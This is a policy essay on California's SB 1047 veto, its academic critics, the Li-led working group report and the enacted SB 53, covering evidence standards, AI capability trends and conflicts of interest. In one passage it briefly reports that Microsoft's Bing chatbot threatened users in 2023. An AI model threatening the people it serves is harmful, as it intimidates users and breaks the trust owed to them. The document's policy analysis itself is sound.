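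The proposal ended with four milestones: a list of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible interventions, and the blueprint itself. It set no dates and assigned the work to no one. Casper and colleagues called the milestones "unworkably vague" and thought researchers had arguably already reached the first, since a public database of AI risks predated the proposal.

By July 2025 all 17 researchers, including Li, had moved to a firmer position, together with Chayes and Cuéllar, the other two leaders of the working group. They no longer asked for a high evidentiary standard, and wanted governments to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm afterwards, and require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to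 test its safeguards. Several of these measures resemble duties in SB 1047. The group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed a different line of argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the comparison holds unless there is a sharp break, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves.

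The latest version is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research nonprofit in November. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress toward self-improving AI to get early warning of its effects. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defense.

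The objection to a law like SB 1047 has changed. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues argued that nobody understood the risks well enough to justify strong rules. Kapoor and colleagues now expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making models safe or restricting who has them can only be part of the answer. Rapid progress in AI undermines the claim that the risks were science fiction, but not this later argument.

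### The cost of waiting for proof

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. Its writers came from several camps and included Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

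Delay is most dangerous when a harm is large and arrives faster than a legislature can respond. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its first required audits would not have started until January 2026, nearly two years later. If California had waited to begin until after a catastrophe, or until it had undeniable proof that one was coming, it would have faced the same delay.

Gathering evidence first may take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this criticism of Anthropic's chief executive, who favors starting with transparency laws and using the results to show lawmakers whether to write stricter ones. Amodei also thinks powerful AI is only one or two years away, which leaves little time for two rounds of legislation.

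Casper and colleagues argued that evidence about AI is also biased toward making it look safe. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Unprecedented harms also leave no record before they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

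They also compared calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

Comparing the academics who opposed SB 1047 to tobacco companies is unfair. Tobacco companies cast doubt on a disease that doctors were already seeing in patients, while SB 1047's critics doubted a kind of catastrophe that no model had yet caused. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a better parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

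That example also helps answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject attempts to put a probability on catastrophe from highly advanced AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A forecast can help people decide what to measure even if it is too uncertain to express as a percentage. Li's working group later took a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts modeling, simulations and historical experience as evidence.

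### Which duties would have produced evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accepted that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they thought it was a reason not to postpone process rules, because documents, tests and incident reports are how a government learns whether it needs to do more.

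Their distinction is useful for SB 1047, which combined both kinds. The table sorts the final text's main duties, most of which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed in its summary of the bill.

| Duty | Kind | What it would have produced or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a redacted safety protocol and review it every year | Process | Outsiders could compare companies' plans |
| Assess risks before release and keep repeatable test records | Process | A record of what each model could do |
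| Hire an outside auditor every year | Process | An independent check on compliance |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Process | Early warning for the state |
| Let employees report dangers | Process | Information that companies might otherwise hide |
| Secure the model and be able to shut it down | Mixed | A working safeguard, which costs more than a document |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Substantive | Could keep a model off the market |

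Only the last duty clearly needed the kind of evidence the critics said was missing, and it relied most on the tests that the August researchers distrusted. A legislator who accepted all of the academics' arguments about evidence could consistently have voted for the first five duties and against the last.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 evidence-seeking measures that governments could adopt without first deciding which risks were real. SB 1047 would have enacted several of them. One lets courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, and the bill would have made this comparison one of four factors in judging reasonable care. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed had this measure in February 2025.

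The line between process rules and substantive rules is less clear in practice, because documents can end up in court. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage. Company lawyers often advise staff not to put dangers in writing, and the researchers think only a legal requirement can overcome that incentive. But Ng feared that a jury would use the records to judge a company's decisions years later. Under SB 1047, a process duty could have placed a substantive burden on developers, especially those deciding whether to publish their model weights.

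Casper and colleagues also argued that the measures would place a fairly light burden on large developers, several of which had already promised to take the most demanding ones. This argument fits the companies SB 1047 covered in 2024 better than it would fit a university consortium with a single model. Casper and colleagues answered the worry that process rules lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded lawmakers.

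The two sides now largely agree on a narrower point, that reporting rules help research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among researchers worldwide, recommends "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

### LeCun's forecast and the capabilities of 2026

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, citing severe risks such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun wrote the next day that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their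 ability to make fast progress".

He gave no date or measure, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but its claim about the pace of progress has held up badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

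AI models kept improving through 2026. On December 1, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), just after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the country's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The employees had named a successful cyberattack on infrastructure as one of the dangers.

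LeCun was closer to right about the difficulty of the next steps. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Progress has been rapid on easy-to-check tasks, such as hacking tests and Olympiad problems. But in the team's first trials of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

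His remark about the companies' lead has also held up better than his remark about speed. By the estimates of Epoch AI and Raschka, the best open models were closer to the best closed ones in late 2026 than in 2024, so the leading companies had not pulled far ahead of everyone else. A small lead is not reassuring about safety, though, because a dangerous capability soon reaches models that anyone can download.

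### Evidence of harm

The evidence on harm is more mixed than the evidence on capability. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues said it was still hard to judge how far practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, would stop such people. The companies considered the risk serious enough to act on, but their caution doesn't show that a model has helped anyone build a weapon.

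The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

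Three weeks later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from their tools. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because attackers could use cheap open models or buy illegally resold access to other models.

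Both sides of the 2024 debate could cite this finding. Supporters of SB 1047 had warned that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks, and it now does. Critics had said that AI would mostly repeat what people could already do, and the NCSC found no novel attacks. But AI can still add a large marginal risk by making an old method much easier to use, so the lack of novelty is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem.

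A rise in ordinary attacks also differs from the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed, because it spreads the damage over many victims, few of whom would lose anything near $500 million. However, the NCSC warned in November that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure would reach Britain within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Such an attack could have met the bill's definition of critical harm if it did enough damage.

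AI progressed faster than LeCun expected, but that does not show that the bill's remedies were right. If SB 1047 had been in force in 2026, the developer of a model that solved the hardest hacking test would have had to decide whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The test result alone could not have settled that, because it does not show how much damage an attacker could do against defended systems. It would have been useful for the law to make the developer write down its reasoning, but 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks voluntarily in 2025.

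The withholding duty would also have hurt defenders. Software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the NCSC says AI helps them find and repair vulnerabilities faster than ever. Keeping a strong model off the market would have denied it to defenders as well as attackers, and Bengio and colleagues thought it was uncertain which side would gain more from AI. In late 2026 the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, which AI developers cannot do for them.

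## How the objections reached the governor, and the critics' own interests

It is unclear how much the academics influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He gave a lack of evidence as one of his main reasons, which suggests they may have persuaded him, but he was wary of regulation before most of them had spoken. There is evidence for only some of the steps between their statements and his decision.

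### From the op-ed to the governor

At a symposium on generative AI at UC Berkeley in May 2024, Newsom warned that over-regulating could put California "in a perilous position". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups quoted the remark when they asked him for a veto on September 6. Li had helped organize the symposium, three months before she published her op-ed. Newsom had also made a similar argument about competitiveness when he resisted a clampdown on self-driving trucks, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

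Business groups quickly used the academics' statements. CalChamber promoted Li's op-ed the day after it appeared, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Two days later, it published an article for its members covering the op-ed, the August researchers' statement and a letter to Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren.

Lofgren wrote that letter on August 7, the day after Li's op-ed, and made two of the same points. She thought the bill largely ignored present harms such as deepfakes and could damage open-source work. She probably reached both views on her own, because her committee had held 15 hearings on AI risks since 2019.

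The link to Li is clearer in a letter that Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California sent Newsom a week later, on August 15 (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy* that the letter prominently cited Li's op-ed. Nancy Pelosi also cited it when she came out against the bill the next day, writing that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". This is the best-documented route from any of the professors to the governor. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, Wiener found the congressional letter "very odd" because members of Congress had never lobbied against one of his state bills before.

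Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo sent the Assembly's speaker another letter on August 19 and copied Newsom. This time House Science Committee Democrats cited other academics instead of Li, including Ryan Schaeffer and two colleagues, who had questioned whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. Lofgren and Eshoo also supported CalCompute and the whistleblower rules, which Li had not mentioned.

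Newsom's words suggest that the congressional letters had some effect. At a conference on September 17 he said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). Lofgren had drawn the same contrast. In his veto message Newsom praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and CalChamber had used the same eight words to summarize Lofgren's August 7 letter. His staff may have taken the phrase from Lofgren or from some common source. Neither Li's op-ed nor the September veto letter overlaps with Newsom's wording in a similar way.

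Industry groups also cited academics as authorities. The business groups that wrote on September 6 said Newsom would be wrong to ignore warnings from academics, among others, but did not name any academics. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight groups including NetChoice signed in August, quoted "independent academic research" concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills on their own. That finding was not relevant to much of SB 1047, which also dealt with people misusing a model.

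After the veto, Ng gave the academics more direct credit in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, thanking Li and Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute for connecting with politicians, and LeCun for his advocacy of open research. He did not say which politicians Li had spoken to or what she had told them. Most of the others he thanked were investors and entrepreneurs, including Martin Casado, a partner at a16z who had "organized significant community efforts", and Garry Tan, who had rallied the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill.

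Newsom clearly trusted Li, since he announced on the day of the veto that she would help lead a group advising him on AI. That does not show she talked him out of signing. Roll Call's list of critics who urged a veto includes Google, Mozilla and the eight House Democrats, but no professors. KQED reports that lobbyists from both sides pressed the governor's office for a month. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that officials without the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects may have decided that a veto was safer. If he is right, the academics could have influenced the decision by making the industry's warnings more credible, but that is an inference.

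### The veto message and the academics' arguments

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the academics on some general principles but took up few of their specific objections.

| Objection | What Newsom wrote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Laws should rest on evidence (Ng, the August researchers) | Rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science" | Yes |
| The size threshold is arbitrary (Li) | Cost and computing power may be the wrong test, because smaller models may be as dangerous | Yes, for a different reason |
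| Regulate uses, not models (Ng) | The bill ignores whether a system operates in "high-risk environments" | Mostly |
| The catastrophes are speculative (LeCun, Ng) | He disagrees with people who see "no problem here to solve" | No |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes (Li) | Other bills he received that year dealt with deepfakes and misinformation | He does not fault SB 1047 for this |
| Developers would be liable for others' misuse (Ng, Li) | "Bad actors" must face severe consequences | He does not discuss developers' liability |
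| Companies would stop releasing open models (Li, LeCun, Gonzalez) | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| University research would suffer (Li, William Wang) | Research institutions help make California a leader, and he will work with "academia" | He mentions universities, but no harm to them |

Newsom's silence about open models is surprising, because at the September 17 conference he had said he feared a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", according to Fortune (2024). He gave no explanation, but he may have dropped the point because the August amendments had weakened it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, report that supporters thought the amendments had largely settled worries about open source.

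Ng read Newsom's veto message as a victory and quoted its remark that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis". Newsom did not define the phrase, which probably means studying how AI capabilities develop over time. Ng also quoted Newsom's praise for evidence-based federal work, but Newsom was describing the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks, which include some of the dangers SB 1047 addressed. Ng left out Newsom's statements that "safety protocols must be adopted", which SB 1047 would have required, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

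Newsom's doubts about the threshold point even further from what Li and Ng wanted. He asked whether the law should be based on cost and computing power or on a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 used both, since the threshold decided who had to assess their model and the assessment decided whether they could release it. Dropping the threshold would have brought many more developers under the law. A university lab that spent $1 million training a model to design proteins would have been far outside SB 1047, but a law based on risk alone might have covered it. Li feared that academia would fall under the rules, and that could then have happened without any increase in public investment.

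Early versions of the bill included a similar-performance test that partly matched what Newsom described, but Wiener dropped it in June after critics objected that it would catch smaller models. Newsom then faulted the bill for covering only the largest models. The business groups had made the same complaint on September 6, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it left cheaper models unchecked. Newsom may have taken the idea from them, though Li's word "arbitrary" could also have prompted it.

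Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. According to Senator Wiener's office, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign, and noted that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect only weeks before. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also expressed doubt that the bill's weakness was the real reason, since the message gave several others.

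The doubts seem justified. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover more models, he could have asked. He had talked for months about California's competitive lead, and protecting it is a more likely motive for the veto.

Regulating applications, as Ng preferred, might also have hurt small developers. Mowshowitz expected this approach to produce a growing list of rules for each use of AI, like those in the EU's AI Act, that would also cover open models. He quoted Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized SB 1047 but shared this worry. Ball's example was a California rule that requires would-be state contractors to document every way they use generative AI.

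### What the critics stood to gain

Li was running a startup when she wrote her op-ed. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, she is cofounder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds models that can interact with the three-dimensional world. a16z, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led its initial funding of $230 million. a16z also led the campaign against SB 1047.

Fortune's byline for Li's op-ed called her a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI" and did not mention Stanford, her startup World Labs or its investors. In the op-ed, she warned that the bill would hurt "little tech", a term for startups, without telling readers that she had one. CalChamber listed her Stanford titles but not World Labs.

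The July 2024 news report *The 'godmother of AI' has a new startup already worth $1 billion* had named a16z and Radical Ventures as Li's backers about three weeks before her op-ed. But readers of the op-ed would have had to know that already or look it up.

The bill would probably not have covered World Labs for some time, because spending $100 million on computing for a single model would have used more than 40 percent of the $230 million it had raised. Li's financial interest was less direct, since startups often build on other companies' open models and her investors had money in many AI companies.

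LeCun's interest was more direct. He worked for Meta, which opposed SB 1047, and the bill would probably have covered the company's next large open model. His job was well known, and Fortune had identified him as Meta's chief scientist in its July article on the debate. But in the *Open Letter* to Newsom he listed himself only as a professor at New York University, while three less prominent signatories gave Meta as their employer.

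The three Berkeley professors at the top of the letter also used their university titles. Stoica and Zaharia had co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company that released an open-weight model called DBRX in March 2024. Gonzalez had co-founded startups including Turi, a machine-learning company that Apple bought in 2016. Ng runs AI Fund, a venture firm that builds and invests in AI startups, and he does not mention it in his letter celebrating the veto. Senior AI researchers often start or advise companies.

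In The Guardian in October 2024, Lovely wrote that Li had "parroted" a16z's misleading talking points without disclosing that the firm had invested in her company. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, republished the article. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accuses Li of falsely claiming that the bill would devastate the open-source community.

Li and a16z made similar arguments. On August 2, four days before the op-ed, a16z (2024) wrote to Wiener that his intentions were good but that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Li likewise called the bill well-meaning and "arbitrarily restrictive". But many opponents used such phrases, and nobody has produced evidence that a16z helped write her op-ed. The bill's text in print on August 6 was unclear about the kill switch, which could explain her main factual mistake. Investors also tend to back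 founders who already share their views, so a shared opinion doesn't show who influenced whom. Even *Lies and deception*, an attack on a16z's campaign that Lovely co-wrote, accepted that Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee had criticized the bill in good faith.

Anyone can check whether the shutdown rule covered downloaded models by reading the bill, and Li's company has no bearing on the answer. Her interests do matter to people who relied on her judgment because they couldn't check the claims themselves. Pelosi's statement appealed to Li's standing as an academic, and many legislators had little else to go on. They should have known that she had also founded a company with funding from a16z, which she or Fortune could have disclosed in one sentence.

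Some of the bill's supporters also had ties. Fortune reported in July that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was behind the bill, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. It also reported that the center received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement. On the September letter's page, signatory Jan Alberts accused supporters of setting up companies to profit from the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the sponsors, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after opponents called it a conflict of interest.

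Giving up the equity removed one financial motive, but he kept his role at xAI, which would have had to follow the bill if it trained a covered model. Li could not have given up her own equity without leaving the company she ran, but she could have disclosed her interest in it.

The politicians who cited academics also had interests. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger...*, noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter for it. This is another possible reason for Pelosi's objections to the bill, though it does not make them wrong.

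In December 2024, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about AI regulation, according to Brice (2024). By then, Newsom had asked Li and two others for advice. One of them, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, had also opposed SB 1047, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in a computing journal.

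## Li's working group and the law that followed

Newsom announced the working group on September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked Li and two colleagues to help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, starting from a scientific analysis of how frontier models and their risks were developing. He had said SB 1047 lacked such an analysis.

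Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Each made a statement that day. Li said that governing AI effectively would require "scientific evidence" about how to encourage innovation and reduce risk. She did not mention SB 1047 or propose any rule.

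### Who wrote the report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has 23 authors: 14 from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. The lead writers were Scott Singer of Carnegie and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had led the 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy. Joseph Gonzalez, one of the five senior advisers, had told Newsom that SB 1047 would end open-source models.

Another 24 people reviewed the draft, including two critics of the bill's approach, Ion Stoica and Arvind Narayanan, and two supporters of the bill, Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig. Reviewers did not necessarily agree with the draft, but people from both sides of the 2024 dispute had a chance to object. Neither Ng nor LeCun was an author or a reviewer.

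The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the draft report on March 18. The group invited comments through an online form and received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, since AI companies already publish safety reports. The group kept the comparisons in the final report but added that it did not mean to suggest the companies had the same motives.

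Some commenters said thresholds based on computing power were necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group responded by strengthening its criticism of thresholds that rely on training computation alone.

The final report, published on June 17, 2025, does not argue for or against any bill. It contains no new forecast of AI progress, although Newsom had asked for a "trajectory analysis". Instead, it relies on the first *International AI Safety Report*, whose experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

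### Acting before anyone is harmed

The working group accepted forecasts as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

Their main historical example was the internet. Researchers were writing about its security problems by the 1970s, when it was still a small government project. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, which became much harder to fix once the internet was a commercial network.

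The report also described how ExxonMobil's researchers accurately modeled global warming while the company publicly called such projections speculative, and used this case to argue for independent checks on what companies say about their own products. It noted that the United States took almost a decade to require seat belts after Volvo introduced the modern design in 1959, and argued that society had only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI.

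These examples show that waiting can cause harm, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the danger was real in all of them. The report includes no case in which lawmakers acted on a forecast that proved wrong, which is what SB 1047's critics were worried about.

The evidence about AI had also changed since the veto. According to the report, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

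The report therefore contradicts one of the 2024 arguments, that a legislature should wait until the harm is more than hypothetical. It supports another, the August researchers' complaint about unscientific testing, since it calls methods for evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc". Someone could accept the whole report and still think that SB 1047 went too far in banning the release of some models based on such tests. The report proposed starting with rules that produce better evidence.

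### What the report recommended

The working group wanted developers to disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and the use of their models. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. Companies already have much of this information, so the group expected disclosure to cost little. A company that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses the model, so the group suggested that websites hosting such models report download figures instead.

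Third-party evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they have less reason to hide bad results. Because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, the working group recommended a legal "safe harbor" for it.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so the working group suggested protecting a wider range of reports. It did not decide whether to cover contractors, because doing so would improve accountability but cost companies more.

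Li's working group proposed a system for reporting AI incidents to the government, similar to those that airlines use to report accidents and vaccine makers use to report side effects. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The group advised starting with a short list of reportable events, because a flood of minor reports could hide the important ones.

An AI law can apply to developers based on company size, training cost, the abilities of their models or the number of users. The choice affects what the law can require, because developers can estimate computing power before training begins but can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, or count its users until they have released it. A rule about precautions during training therefore can't depend on user numbers.

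The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. According to the report, computing power works best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who need closer scrutiny. SB 1047 had used it in much the same way. Li had called the bill's thresholds arbitrary, but the report, which she co-led, described thresholds as "imperfect but necessary".

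The report, like SB 1047, focuses on frontier models. Li had criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes. Her group listed both among the harms with established evidence but made no specific recommendations about them, explaining that Newsom had asked about frontier models.

### What SB 53 took from the report

By September 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained several of the group's recommendations. Its opening findings repeat some of the report's key principles almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The same sentence in the enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves out third-party evaluations.

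SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Before releasing one, they must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

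Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, following the report's advice to keep thresholds up to date.

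According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments shortly before the final vote weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law also has no safe harbor for outside researchers, so third-party evaluation was the least adopted of the report's main recommendations. A large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to use any.

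The revenue threshold also went against the report's advice, as the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators. They quoted the working group's warning about small companies to argue that SB 53 would miss dangerous models. Business groups had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 in 2024.

### What SB 53 left out of SB 1047

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing the most dangerous models, and its rules on shutdowns and on the customers of large computing clusters. Each large developer decides how to manage the risks and publishes its approach, and the state can penalize it for not following that approach. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, welcomed its use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

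SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of disaster. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user.

In the earlier example, a stranger's fine-tuned copy causes $600 million in damage to a power grid. SB 1047 could have made the original developer pay damages and a penalty if the developer had been careless. Under SB 53, the developer would probably not even have to report the attack if few people were hurt, because the damage is too small and a human directed the attack. The victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

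That is a large gap, because the increase in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in late 2026 came from people using AI tools. Ng and Li had objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse, and SB 53 gave them most of what they wanted on this point.

SB 53 also avoids the problem Ng saw in asking developers to certify their safety under penalty of perjury. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

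The penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The maximum is small even for a large company, about 1 percent of the computing cost of a model that only just met SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general might matter more than the fine.

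SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and outsiders still have little official information about how well it works. They can read the companies' frameworks and model reports. But incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by January 1, 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, the public may not learn much from summaries that remove every identifying detail.

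### Universities and open-weight models under SB 53

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. It also dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, so it would cover a university that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, even if the training cost less than that.

The revenue threshold, which was meant to spare startups, could make this worse. The law counts a developer's total "gross revenues", not just its income from AI, so a university such as Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year, could have the same duties as a large technology company. The working group had warned about this problem for established companies that were only experimenting with AI. It isn't clear whether the law would cover a public university, because it does not define "person".

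This is still very unlikely, given the size of university clusters. The duties would also be lighter than those Li feared in 2024. A university would have to publish a framework and reports, but it would not need an annual audit. A chemistry department could try the model before any legally required assessment, although the university would have to follow its own rules on internal use.

These duties do not apply to researchers who fine-tune a downloaded model, because they would have to use more than 10^26 operations themselves to count as frontier developers.

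In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the University of California as a supporter. The university had no known institutional position on SB 1047. The analysis does not give the university's reasons for supporting SB 53, but one may have been CalCompute, which the university might host.

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Publishing the weights counts as releasing the model, so the developer must publish the same reports as a company that keeps its weights private. The law does not forbid publishing weights or require developers to control downloaded copies.

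A developer's own promises could still restrict it. If Meta promised in its framework not to publish a model with certain abilities, the state could penalize Meta for publishing one. Meta could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This might encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

The business groups also wanted the law to say that a developer's duties end once an unrelated party has substantially modified its model. Legislators did not add this, but the omission matters much less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not make developers pay for the harm a modified copy causes.

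### Li's op-ed, the report and the two bills

| Subject | Li's op-ed, August 2024 | Working group's report, June 2025 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Objects to holding developers liable for others' misuse | No new liability; expects disclosure to reduce lawsuits | Damages and penalties for harm when a developer has breached a duty | Up to $1 million per violation of the publication, reporting or honesty rules, or of the developer's own framework |
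| Shutdown | Objects to the "kill switch" | No recommendation | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Thresholds | Calls them arbitrary | Computing power as a first filter; advises against company size | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
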